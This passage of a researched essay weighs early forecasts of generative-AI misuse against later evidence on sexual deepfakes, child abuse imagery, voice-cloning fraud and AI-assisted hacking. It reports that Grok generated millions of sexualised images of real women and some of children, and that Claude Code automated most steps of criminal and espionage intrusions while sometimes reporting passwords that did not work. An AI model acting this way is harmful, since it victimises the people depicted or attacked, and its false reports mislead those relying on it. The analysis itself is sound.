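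Mostaque also told Olson that he expected 99% of users to have good intentions. He may well have been right, but if a tool has ten million users, the other 1% is 100,000 people. OpenAI had foreseen that its own caution might not be enough. Its risk document for DALL-E 2, quoted in a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive, warned that showing what the technology could do might lead others to invest in it. Stable Diffusion came out less than five months later.

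### What people already knew in 2022

Anyone assessing these models in 2022 could look up how people had used the previous generation of tools. In September 2019 Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that tracked deepfakes, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, nearly twice as many as it had found at the end of 2018. It classed 96% of them as non-consensual pornography. Public debate at the time was mainly about fake videos of politicians, which made up a tiny part of the total.

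A year later the same company, by then called Sensity, investigated an automated service on the messaging app Telegram that produced fake nude images from ordinary photographs of women. Kapoor and colleagues cite its finding that people had used the service to make over 100,000 sexualised images. Early deepfake pornography had mostly targeted actresses and singers, but when the operators polled the service's users, 63% said they were mainly interested in women they knew in real life.

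These findings undermine the comparison with Photoshop, because by 2020 Photoshop was no longer the most worrying existing tool. But a sceptic could use them to argue more convincingly that the models of 2022 may only have continued what was happening anyway, since an automated service had already reached 100,000 images. Kapoor and colleagues reply that the newer open models could be adapted to depict a particular person, and that people with no expertise could use an adapted version once somebody had shared it. So the models did add risk, though less than a comparison with Photoshop would suggest.

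### Why the comparison failed

Added risk depends at least as much on how many people will try to make a fake as on how good the best fake could be, and the Photoshop argument addresses only the second. Few people had both the skill to make a convincing sexual fake and the wish to make one of somebody they knew. Once a tool removed the need for skill, anyone with the wish could make one, including children.

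The time it took to edit a photograph also deterred some misuse. A teenager who is angry with a classmate, or showing off, is unlikely to spend an evening learning to edit photographs and may well have thought better of it by the next day. If making the fake takes a minute, they can finish it before they reconsider. The time required also used to protect people who were not famous. Hobbyists put hours into fakes of film stars because other hobbyists would admire the result, but hardly anyone would put the same work into a fake of a stranger's neighbour.

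This harm differs from pornography in general because the images resemble a person the user has chosen. There was already more pornography online than anyone could watch, so a model that only added to it would have changed little. The new tools let users make pornographic images of a particular classmate, teacher or former girlfriend, and very few such images had existed before.

The sceptics' comparison worked much better for political fakes than for sexual ones. A political fake needs a large audience that is willing to believe it, but a sexual fake can humiliate its target in a group chat of twenty people who all know it isn't real. If people stopped trusting pictures, as Mostaque expected, that would do little to help the victims, who suffer from being shown that way whether or not anyone is fooled.

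### Child abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and gets it removed, has published some of the most careful counts.

| Period | What the IWF counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| One month in 2023 | AI-made images posted to a single dark-web forum | 20,254 |
| 2023 | Reports confirmed to contain AI-made abuse imagery | 51 |
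| 2024 | Reports confirmed to contain AI-made abuse imagery | 245 |
| 2024 | AI-made abuse videos | 13 |
| 2025 | AI-made abuse videos | 3,440 |

Not all of the images in the forum figure were illegal. The IWF's analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 of them broke British law. Adding the rows together would be misleading, because a single report can cover one picture or thousands. The IWF also finds more when it looks harder or in new places, so the rise from 51 reports to 245 does not necessarily mean that crime rose fivefold.

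The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,440 in a year, and extra searching is unlikely to explain such a large increase. The rise came as video models improved, and is the clearest case in these figures of a harm growing along with a capability. Photo-editing software had never offered a comparable way to produce video.

Much AI-generated abuse imagery shows real children, including past victims of abuse whose pictures offenders already had. Wholly synthetic imagery, which some people regard as victimless, can still harm children, because the police may have to spend time establishing that no real child is involved, which delays the rescue of a child who does need it.

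### Schools and "nudify" services

In a US survey about the 2023–24 school year by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, 15% of high school students said they knew of a sexually explicit deepfake of someone connected with their school. A thousand students can hear about the same incident, so this figure doesn't show how many were victims. Thorn, an American child protection group, asked about direct experience in a survey it published in 2025. About one in eight teenagers knew someone who had been targeted, and one in 17 said they had been targeted themselves. People may conceal such experiences or define them differently, but even half that rate would mean several victims in an ordinary school.

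These pupils' classmates could use "nudify" services, which are websites and apps that sell fake nude images made from ordinary photographs, and most were not running models on their own computers. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, found that 34 such services drew more than 24 million visitors in September 2023, and it linked their growth to the availability of open image models. In 2025 the investigative publication *Indicator* estimated that 85 of these sites drew an average of 18.5 million visitors a month and earned up to $36 million a year combined.

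Traffic is a poor measure of harm, because some visitors make nothing and others make a hundred images. The two studies also covered different sites, so the lower figure for 2025 doesn't show a decline. But the revenue estimate indicates a business with paying customers, and the trade in Photoshop fakes had never grown this large.

### Grok, January 2026

In late December 2025, users of the social network X found they could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to change it. Many asked it to put women in bikinis or remove their clothes, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) described a deluge of complaints by January 3, and a message from Grok's account acknowledged lapses in the safeguards.

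There are several estimates of the scale, and they measure different things.

| Source of the estimate | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Oh, deepfake researcher | 24 hours in early January | About 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour |
| *The New York Times* | Nine days | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, out of more than 4.4 million images |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days | About 3 million sexualised images, of which about 23,000 showed children |

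Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) published Oh's count and compared it with five other leading websites for such material, which averaged 79 new images an hour. If a skilled editor took half an hour per picture, matching Grok's output would require 3,350 editors working around the clock.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, give lower figures than the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, partly because their total covers only women and fewer days. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the Center took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok had made and scaled up the result. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of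 the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised.

The sample is so large that chance has little effect on the 3 million figure. The estimate for children is less certain, because it rests on only about 100 pictures in the sample and the Center used AI to help with the sorting. Chance alone could put the true number anywhere between roughly 18,000 and 28,000. The Center also counted all sexualised images, not only those made without consent. Some users will have posted pictures of themselves, and some of the people shown may not exist. Nobody has published a reliable count of the victims, but the complaints show that there were a great many.

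Grok was a closed model. Kapoor and colleagues had noted in 2024 that the developer of a closed model can enforce limits on sexual images, and OpenAI had done so in 2022, but xAI did not do so effectively. A company that runs its own service can, however, change it within days. On January 14, according to a Futurism timeline, X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and that it would block users from generating such images wherever they were illegal. More than a week later, Engadget reported that the separate Grok app was still undressing real people in pictures.

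Governments responded at different speeds. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok within about two weeks of the first wave. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on January 12, and the European Commission opened its own later that month. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, put the possible European fine at 6% of X's annual revenue, but noted that the legal status of "undressed" pictures without nudity was unsettled. In the United States, Grok was still operating with little government intervention as of January 19, according to Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026).

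### The Take It Down Act

The United States already had a law on the subject, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, whether real or AI-made. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. The act also requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement and can treat failure to comply as an unfair or deceptive business practice.

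Congress gave platforms a year to prepare, so the removal duty did not begin until May 19, 2026, four months after the Grok scandal. Even if it had been in force, it would have covered only part of what happened. The act defines an intimate image as one showing nudity or sexual conduct, which excludes most pictures of women in bikinis. The act criminalizes publishing an image or threatening to publish one, so it does not cover someone who makes a fake and keeps it private. Platforms have to remove an image only after a request, so a victim must first find out about it, and by then classmates or colleagues may have seen it.

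### What the sceptics got right

The sceptics were right that the abuse predated AI image generators. Kapoor and colleagues trace sexual fakes made with Photoshop back to at least 2009. DeepLearning.AI made the Photoshop comparison again during the Grok scandal, but sensibly concluded that the law should ban non-consensual sexual images of identifiable people, whatever tool produced them. The Take It Down Act largely follows that principle, since it covers real photographs as well as fakes.

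They were probably also right that most image generation is harmless. DALL-E 2's early figures weakly support this, and people use image models every day for illustrations, advertisements and jokes. The 65% figure for Grok is weak evidence about image generation as a whole, because it comes from one account during a craze for exactly this kind of picture. Banning the technology would have deprived many people of something they value, and a ban would have been hard to enforce on models that already run on an ordinary laptop or phone.

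That leaves distribution as the more promising place to intervene. Kapoor and colleagues thought it feasible to crack down on the sharing of models tailored for sexual abuse, and on the images themselves. They cite StopNCII, a nonprofit that helps platforms take down known images. The Grok case partly supports their view, because X both made the pictures and published them, and pressure on that one company changed what its users could do. They acknowledge that the approach works much less well against encrypted chats and anonymous forums. It also can't help when a picture has gone round a single classroom before any moderator sees it.

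The argument that image models would add little misuse risk because photo editing already existed **failed** as a general claim. It was roughly right about political fakes up to 2024 but badly wrong about sexual images of private people and of children. Kapoor and colleagues had already found a considerable added risk from such images by February 2024. Mostaque's forecast that wide use would negate the harms also failed, because use and harm grew together. His estimate that 99% of users would mean well is unresolved because nobody has measured it. OpenAI's warning that its demonstration could spur others to build similar systems proved right within five months.

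This misjudgment is harder to excuse than one that was reasonable on the evidence of its day. Deeptrace had published its count in 2019 and its report on the Telegram service in 2020, so by the 2022 releases anyone could have known what form a large share of the misuse would take, and that most of the victims would be women and girls.

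## Voice cloning: known danger, unexpected pattern of loss

Cloning software clearly did something older tools could not, because voices had never had an equivalent of Photoshop. Sound editors could cut and splice recordings, but making a person appear to say something entirely new took a skilled impressionist, and impressionists study presidents and film stars, not private individuals such as a stranger's grandson.

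In November 2016 Adobe demonstrated VoCo, a research prototype that could insert words a speaker had never said into a recording. VoCo needed about 20 minutes of the person's speech, and Adobe never sold it. In April 2017 Lyrebird, a start-up in Montreal, announced a voice-cloning system that needed about one minute.

Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, used voice cloning as their main example of how a new capability leads to harm. They expected people to misuse it for scams, political propaganda and market manipulation, and cited a news report that criminals were already stealing money with synthetic voices. Lasting misuse, they argued, depends on whether criminals know about the capability, how hard it is to use, and whether it pays well enough for them to continue. Phone scams were already an established business, so scammers could use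 cloned voices without changing their strategy. In the United States, they could also easily make a call appear to come from a relative's number. Ovadya and Whittlestone had thus described most of what a fake family emergency requires three and a half years before convincing clones were on general sale, though they could not yet know how well the scam would pay.

Ovadya and Whittlestone also objected to the argument that a capability is probably harmless because nobody has misused it so far. It may be unused only because nobody has built an easy-to-use product yet. Once somebody does, and criminals find it profitable, access is very hard to reverse, a problem the two researchers called the access ratchet.

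### ElevenLabs and OpenAI

ElevenLabs, a start-up, opened a public test version of its voice service in January 2023. According to Vice, users could sign up quickly and clone a voice from a clean recording of just over a minute. About a week later, users of the anonymous forum 4chan were sharing clips of familiar voices making racist and violent remarks. In one, a voice like the actor Emma Watson's read from *Mein Kampf*. A post containing many of the clips linked to the ElevenLabs service, which suggests, but does not prove, that the clips were made with it.

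ElevenLabs acknowledged "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases", though it described use of the technology as overwhelmingly positive. It could trace any clip to the account that made it, and was now considering asking for payment details or proof of identity, or checking every cloning request by hand. The need for such safeguards was foreseeable, since Ovadya and Whittlestone had reported in 2019 that Lyrebird made users read out particular phrases so that they couldn't just upload someone else's recording.

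As with GPT-2, forum posts could show only public misuse, so that first week was a poor guide to how fraudsters would use the service.

OpenAI already had a similar model, Voice Engine. The company's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) dates the first version to late 2022. During 2023 OpenAI used the model for the preset voices in ChatGPT and in a speech product for developers, using samples from professional actors. OpenAI did not let customers clone voices they chose themselves.

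OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (March 2024) announced that Voice Engine could imitate a speaker from a single 15-second sample, and that the company would preview the model without releasing it widely. The Japan Times reported that about ten developers had access. OpenAI had planned to admit as many as 100 but cut the number after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and artists.

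Those developers had to get each speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-made. They could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored how its partners used the model. Before any wide release, it wanted a way to check that speakers were knowingly adding their own voices, and a "no-go" list to block voices that sounded too much like prominent people. It also urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity.

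### What withholding achieved

More than a year after the preview, BGR reported that Voice Engine was still open only to a short list of partners. OpenAI now sells voice cloning to approved customers through a product called Custom Voices. Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, announced broader access to it, but only for "eligible customers". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) still told developers to ask its sales team about eligibility. OpenAI's instructions for Custom Voices require at least five seconds of speech, plus a separate recording in which the same person reads a sentence of consent. They don't mention Voice Engine, so Custom Voices may run on a successor.

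When OpenAI announced its preview, several start-ups already sold voice cloning, some of them to the general public (Fortune, 2024). In January 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-TTS, which can clone a voice from three seconds of speech, according to its *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026). Its licence lets anyone download, modify and use it. The larger version has 1.7 billion parameters, according to the blogger duarteocarmo in *TTS doesn't suck anymore*. That is only slightly more than the full GPT-2, so it can run on a home computer.

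Two large American companies, xAI and Microsoft, chose controls more like OpenAI's. *xAI's new Custom Voices feature turns a minute of speech* (The Decoder) describes a check in which the user reads a passphrase aloud and software compares that voice with the sample. xAI says this makes it impossible to clone anyone else's voice, but that is the company's own assessment. Microsoft makes customers apply for access, according to its *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026).

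| System | Date | Speech needed | Who could clone a voice with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe VoCo | November 2016 | About 20 minutes | Nobody outside Adobe |
| Lyrebird | April 2017 | About 1 minute | Users who read set phrases |
| ElevenLabs | January 2023 | Just over 1 minute | Anyone who signed up |
| OpenAI Voice Engine | March 2024 | 15 seconds | About ten developers |
| Alibaba Qwen3-TTS | January 2026 | 3 seconds | Anyone |
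| xAI Custom Voices | Spring 2026 | About 1 minute | Users who pass a voice check |
| Microsoft MAI-Voice-2 | June 2026 | 5 to 60 seconds | Approved applicants |
| OpenAI Custom Voices | September 2026 | At least 5 seconds | Approved customers, with recorded consent |

These are the developers' own figures, and a system that accepts a short sample may still produce a poor clone. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-TTS with three other downloadable systems on read, conversational and emotional speech and on air traffic control messages. Qwen3-TTS was the easiest to understand but did less well on rhythm and intonation. The kind of speech explained four times as much of the variation in results as the choice of system did. If criminals can choose among several systems of similar quality, they lose little when a company withholds another one, although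 the study did not test Voice Engine.

The decision did keep a cloning tool out of ChatGPT. Ovadya and Whittlestone pointed out that ready-made products mainly help people with little skill or only a weak wish to do harm, and Grok's image editing later confirmed this. So OpenAI may have prevented much casual impersonation, but it can hardly have hindered organised fraudsters.

OpenAI's consent rule stops people from cloning a stranger's voice from an old video, but it could also exclude some of the patients who would benefit most. Doctors testing Voice Engine at a Rhode Island health system restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, using the soundtrack of a video she had made for a school project. Under the current rule she would have to read the consent sentence aloud, which a patient in her condition might be unable to do.

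OpenAI was right that voice cloning carried serious risks, as the harm done with other companies' tools showed. It is still unclear whether a wide release of Voice Engine would have increased that harm, but it would probably have added little to organised fraud because so many substitutes were on sale.

### The FBI's figures for 2025

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the most detailed official figures on what AI-related fraud costs Americans. It compiles complaints from the public to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which received just over a million in 2025, with reported losses of about $20.9 billion. Of these complaints, 22,364 (2.2%) mentioned AI, with reported losses of about $893 million (4.3% of the total).

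| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints | Share of all losses to that type of crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
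| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money. The FBI notes that a cloned voice can make the request more convincing, and criminals have also used cloned voices in live video calls. Victims reported losing over $5 million to "distress" calls, a form of confidence fraud in which a supposed relative begs for money after an accident or arrest. These calls best fit what Ovadya and Whittlestone described, but reported losses to investment fraud were about 125 times as large.

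Older people's share of AI-related losses was almost the same as their share of losses of every kind. Those aged 60 and over reported $352 million of the AI-related losses, or 39%, compared with 37% of all losses.

### What a mention of AI can show

A complaint counts as "AI related" if it mentions artificial intelligence. A victim may mention AI because the caller's voice sounded synthetic, or only because a salesman promised profits from an AI trading program that never existed. The second kind of complaint could inflate the investment figure in particular. But a victim who never suspects a clone won't mention one, and better clones are harder to notice. Many victims don't report the crime at all.

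SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". The true cost may well be higher, but it could also be lower, because some of that money may have gone to criminals who never used AI. The FBI makes a similar mistake when it compares the $632 million with the more than $8 billion lost to all investment fraud and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. Many probably don't, but the gap doesn't show that, because criminals ran investment frauds long before they had AI.

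The $893 million also does not measure added risk, and it cannot be compared with earlier figures because the FBI did not track mentions of AI in 2023 or 2024. Total reported losses rose by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, before ElevenLabs opened its service, and by 21%, 33% and 26% in the next three years. Fraud was therefore already growing fast for other reasons. AI may still have contributed, since losses rose most in dollar terms in 2025, by about $4.3 billion.

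The Federal Trade Commission's count has the same limits. Reported losses to imposter scams were $3.5 billion in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 level (FTC, 2026). That total covers all imposter scams, whether or not they used AI, and the comparison starts well before convincing voice clones were easy to buy. The FTC and FBI totals also shouldn't be added together, because some victims report to both agencies.

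Money is also a poor measure of some of these harms. Among complaints that mention AI, extortion is the second most common type, after investment fraud, but it accounts for very little of the loss. The total doesn't include the distress of a mother who hears what seems to be her daughter screaming, then finds the girl safe before paying anything.

### Testing the ranking

For distress calls to have actually cost as much as investment fraud, a dollar lost to them would have to be about 125 times less likely to appear in the FBI's figures, which is hard to believe. A smaller difference is plausible, because a grandfather who handed over $3,000 may feel foolish and tell nobody, while people whose investment complaints mentioned AI lost an average of $145,000 and have more reason to seek help.

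Mislabelled complaints alone would not reverse the ranking either. If nine-tenths of the investment losses came from cases where AI was only part of the sales pitch, the remaining $63 million would still be 12 times the distress losses. Mislabelling and undercounting together might reverse it, because distress losses would then need to be only 12 times less likely to be counted than investment losses. The FBI's table also leaves about $95 million of AI-related losses uncategorized, but investment losses would still be six times as large as distress losses if all of that money had gone to distress callers.

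The comparison is less secure for voice cloning than for AI as a whole, because the FBI does not separate voice from text or video. It says investment fraudsters use AI both to hold thousands of written conversations and to fake the voices and faces of celebrities and chief executives. If cloned voices played a part in even 1% of the $632 million lost to investment fraud, that would exceed the $5 million lost to distress calls. This seems likely, but nobody has measured it. The $5 million may also include distress calls made without AI, in which case the losses from cloned distress calls are even smaller.

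Investment fraud probably pays better than distress calls. A distress call usually produces one payment, limited to what a frightened person can send that day, and the scam ends if the victim calls the real relative. Investment fraudsters can keep a victim paying for months by showing fake profits, then charge invented taxes and fees when the victim tries to withdraw. They can also use one celebrity's cloned voice to target thousands of people, whereas a distress caller needs a new clone for each family.

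The length of recording needed to clone a voice, which developers advertised and critics worried about, hardly matters for fraud that impersonates celebrities and chief executives. They have left hours of recordings online, so even the 20 minutes that VoCo needed would have been easy to find. The drop to three seconds mainly exposed private people, whose voices scammers can clone to make fake distress calls to their relatives.

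Ovadya and Whittlestone correctly warned in 2019 that criminals would use cloned voices for scams. Their warning was broad enough to cover investment fraud, but their detailed example was a phone scam, and the market manipulation they mentioned means moving prices, not selling fake investments. OpenAI's 2024 announcement focused on elections and bank security. Neither source described a famous person's cloned voice recommending a fraudulent investment, though OpenAI's proposed no-go list would have helped to block such a recording. A consent check would also block it, but someone can avoid both safeguards by downloading a model without them.

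## Code models: from "no material change" to finding flaws in every major system

In July 2021 OpenAI published a paper on Codex, a model it had trained on public code from GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. Codex could turn a brief description in English into a short program, at about the level of an easy job-interview question, and GitHub used it in a coding assistant called Copilot. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI also considered whether criminals would find the model useful. It concluded that Codex models, as capable as they then were, did "not materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development." (Malware is software written to do harm, such as ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay.)

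OpenAI based this on several tests. Codex was bad at writing complete malicious programs, though it could write some of the parts, including parts that legitimate software also needs. At finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker misuse a program, it never did better than simple scanners that check code against a list of known mistakes. It was also no better than an ordinary language model at writing phishing messages. OpenAI consulted professional threat analysts and monitored online forums, where people were enthusiastic about automating programming but did not mention using language models to make malware.

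This was a proper comparison with the baseline, since attackers already had the scanners and the other tools. But "barrier to entry" refers to beginners, and none of the tests compared beginners with and without Codex. The forum monitoring had the same weakness as it had with GPT-2, because skilled groups do not announce their plans. The conclusion was still very plausible, because a model that struggled with anything much longer than a single function was not going to take a beginner from an idea to working ransomware.

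OpenAI expected more powerful models to bring further advances, and it predicted that sufficiently capable ones would excel at finding flaws that simple scanners miss, such as a program that lets the wrong person approve a payment. It thought that access limits and monitoring could contain misuse in the near term but might not keep pace with better models. It also named one possible exception to its verdict. It said code models might help criminals write malware that keeps changing its form to evade antivirus programs.

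### Similar verdicts on newer models

A year later, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A hazard analysis framework for code synthesis large language models*, set out a way to look for hazards in models like Codex. They proposed measuring how complex an instruction a model could understand and carry out, compared with a person. Repeated measurements would show how fast models were improving, so they would be a better guide to future models than a test of whether the present model can write malware. They also acknowledged that many of the safety effects were still unknown or unexplored.

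In December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release, CyberScoop's *ChatGPT shows promise of using AI to write malware* quoted the 2021 verdict, although OpenAI had not tested ChatGPT for the 2021 paper. The article added that the position might change as models advanced. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, had given ChatGPT a beginner's security exercise. It found the flaw, made a small mistake in exploiting it, and got it right when he told it to look again. He predicted that a model "in the next couple years" would be able to write attack code for flaws in real software. Matt Suiche of the security company Magnet Forensics was more sceptical, saying that modern attacks require new techniques, which AI could not yet invent.

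Before releasing a code model with open weights in August 2023, Meta asked security specialists to try to misuse it. *Code Llama* (2023) reports that some of them doubted that a model's ability to write malicious code mattered much. One pointed out that plenty of malware was already available online, and that even an expert would gain little because writing the code is not usually the hard part.

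*Hacking with AI*, published in February 2024 by DFRLab, part of the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, was a more systematic assessment. It divided hacking into phases, from gathering information about a target to avoiding detection, and considered whether language models helped beginners, experts or both in each. Models could most clearly help both groups deceive people, for example with phishing emails and fake voices. They also sped up collecting public information. They did not appear to find vulnerabilities better than existing tools, and there was no evidence yet that they could complete several phases without a person.

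The researchers had also run a small experiment in June 2023. They gave four people, three of whom had never programmed, a week of online hacking games with either ChatGPT or Google Search. ChatGPT helped them produce working code faster, but they were ill-equipped to notice when it was wrong. Four people are far too few to show how large the effect was, but the experiment did test beginners, which the Codex paper had not done.

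Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reached broadly similar conclusions in January 2024. It also forecast that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, mainly by improving methods that attackers already used. A month later, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws.

Test scores from 2024 seemed to support these judgments. Cybench is a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, in which contestants break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, solved five of them (12.5%). The leading models of the time finished only tasks that the fastest human team had solved in 11 minutes or less, while the hardest had taken people more than a day.

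*RedCode* (2024) compared ordinary language models with agents, which are models connected to tools so they can carry out many steps with little human direction. The agents were better at writing malware because they could test and revise their code. The researchers submitted the code to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, and it flagged relatively few files as malicious. They took this as a sign that machine-written malware was still far behind human-written malware. That was probably true in 2024, but the test doesn't show it, because antivirus programs can also miss effective malware that is new to them.

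Several of these assessors had correctly noticed that writing malicious code is only a small part of an attack. This was reassuring only if models could not learn the rest: choosing a target, finding a way in and working out what to do when something fails. These are skills that a better model could supply to a novice hacker, whereas it couldn't give propagandists the audience they lacked.

### Agents that carry out attacks

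In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. An extortion campaign of this size would earlier have suggested a team.

Three months later Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group that it linked to the Chinese state. The group tried to enter about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. According to the OECD incident monitor entry *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025), Claude Code automated 80% to 90% of the tactical hacking tasks. People still chose the targets and approved the most important steps, so the percentage shows how much labour the agent replaced but little about how much judgment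 it exercised. Claude also made things up, and sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

Two less famous cases are more relevant to what OpenAI had said about the barrier to entry. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of attacks by people who used or probably used AI, includes a novice who built malware with a model's help in March 2025 and a business that sold ransomware made without coding skills in January 2025. It rates AI use as confirmed in both cases. It also includes teenagers who breached two Japanese companies in early 2025, but rates AI use there as only suspected.

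Scores on hacking tests rose quickly in the same period. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that its models' success rate on competition-style challenges had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Cybench uses different challenges, so these figures can't be compared with GPT-4o's 12.5%, but a near-tripling on the same test in three months was a clear sign that the 2024 assessments were out of date.

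In February 2026 OpenAI rated a model "High" for cyber capability for the first time. The model was GPT-5.3-Codex, a distant successor to the Codex of 2021. Under OpenAI's rules, a model qualifies if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but it could not rule it out, so it applied the rating and extra safeguards as a precaution. This reversed the burden of proof from 2021, when a lack of evidence that Codex helped attackers was grounds for a reassuring verdict.

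### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had within a few weeks found thousands of serious vulnerabilities that the software's makers had not known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance, and Anthropic judged that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at this work.

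The examples Anthropic published were old flaws in well-inspected software. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another had existed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the problem. Mythos Preview also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to gain complete control of a machine. The software's developers fixed all of these flaws before the announcement.

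Anthropic was assessing its own product, and calling a model too dangerous to sell is good publicity, as OpenAI's critics had pointed out in 2019. But Anthropic's claim was much easier to check than the claims about GPT-2. The developers who repaired the flaws could see whether they were real. For many of the flaws not yet repaired, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, which identifies a document like a fingerprint without revealing its contents. Once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can confirm that they match the hash and that the company knew of the flaw in April. The count of "thousands" is harder to interpret, because a flaw can be technically serious but never useful to a criminal.

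Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It set aside up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source security. Anthropic expected models of similar ability to reach people who would exploit software flaws before long, and it wanted defenders to find and repair those flaws first. OpenAI had delayed GPT-2 mainly so that people could discuss and study the problem. Anthropic's delay had a more concrete use, because any flaw that partners repaired during it would be gone by the time attackers had similar models.

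Anthropic intended from the start to release models of this class more widely once it had better safeguards. On October 6, 2026, it opened an expanded programme with three levels of access, through which security professionals could apply to use Claude Mythos 5.1 and other models with fewer restrictions. On November 9, it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. In seven months, Anthropic had moved from withholding such a model from the public to relying on safeguards and checks on who the user is.

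### Attacks outside the laboratory

Google's security researchers described attackers' use of AI in increasingly strong terms over about a year. In 2025 the Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first malware that queried a language model while running, partly to disguise its own code. This was close to the exception OpenAI had made in 2021. The group described such malware as still nascent, but by May 2026 it described a shift towards use on an industrial scale. Its November report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), said that AI agents' activity had crossed "a significant threshold".

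The main evidence for this was a campaign against French media, entertainment and education websites. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's analysts believe no person was involved at any stage of the intrusion. The attackers' system targeted flaws in widely used software soon after the makers published fixes. Google inferred from comments in the code that the attackers spoke Russian, but it did not name a group or a country. It also noted that automated attacks leave conspicuous traces, which make them easier to investigate.

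Many attempts may produce few working attacks. After the makers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, fixed two flaws on October 21, hundreds of programs that supposedly exploited the flaws appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them.

Google also counts zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows of them. It recorded an average of eight a month in 2025, 11 a month earlier in 2026 and 22 in August. A rise from 11 to 22 would rarely happen by chance alone, but August is a single month and may have been unusual. Google's figures do not show how many of these attackers had used AI, and investigators with better tools may be noticing more of the zero-days that attackers use.

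*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's NCSC had also seen a marked rise in such attacks since September. But the agency said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that their tools gave them no capability a typical attacker would otherwise lack. The attackers had gained speed, scale and persistence at lower cost, partly by combining freely available attack software with cheap open models. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) adds that Italy's national response team had seen AI agents break into many systems within a few hours.

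The British assessment is still that AI doesn't let typical attackers do anything they couldn't do before. But the added-risk formula also multiplies by the number of attempts, and the increase came from there. On December 1 the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a warning about progress in the most advanced models. The warning is compatible with the assessment, because the assessment covers what attackers were using that autumn and the warning covers what the best models can do.

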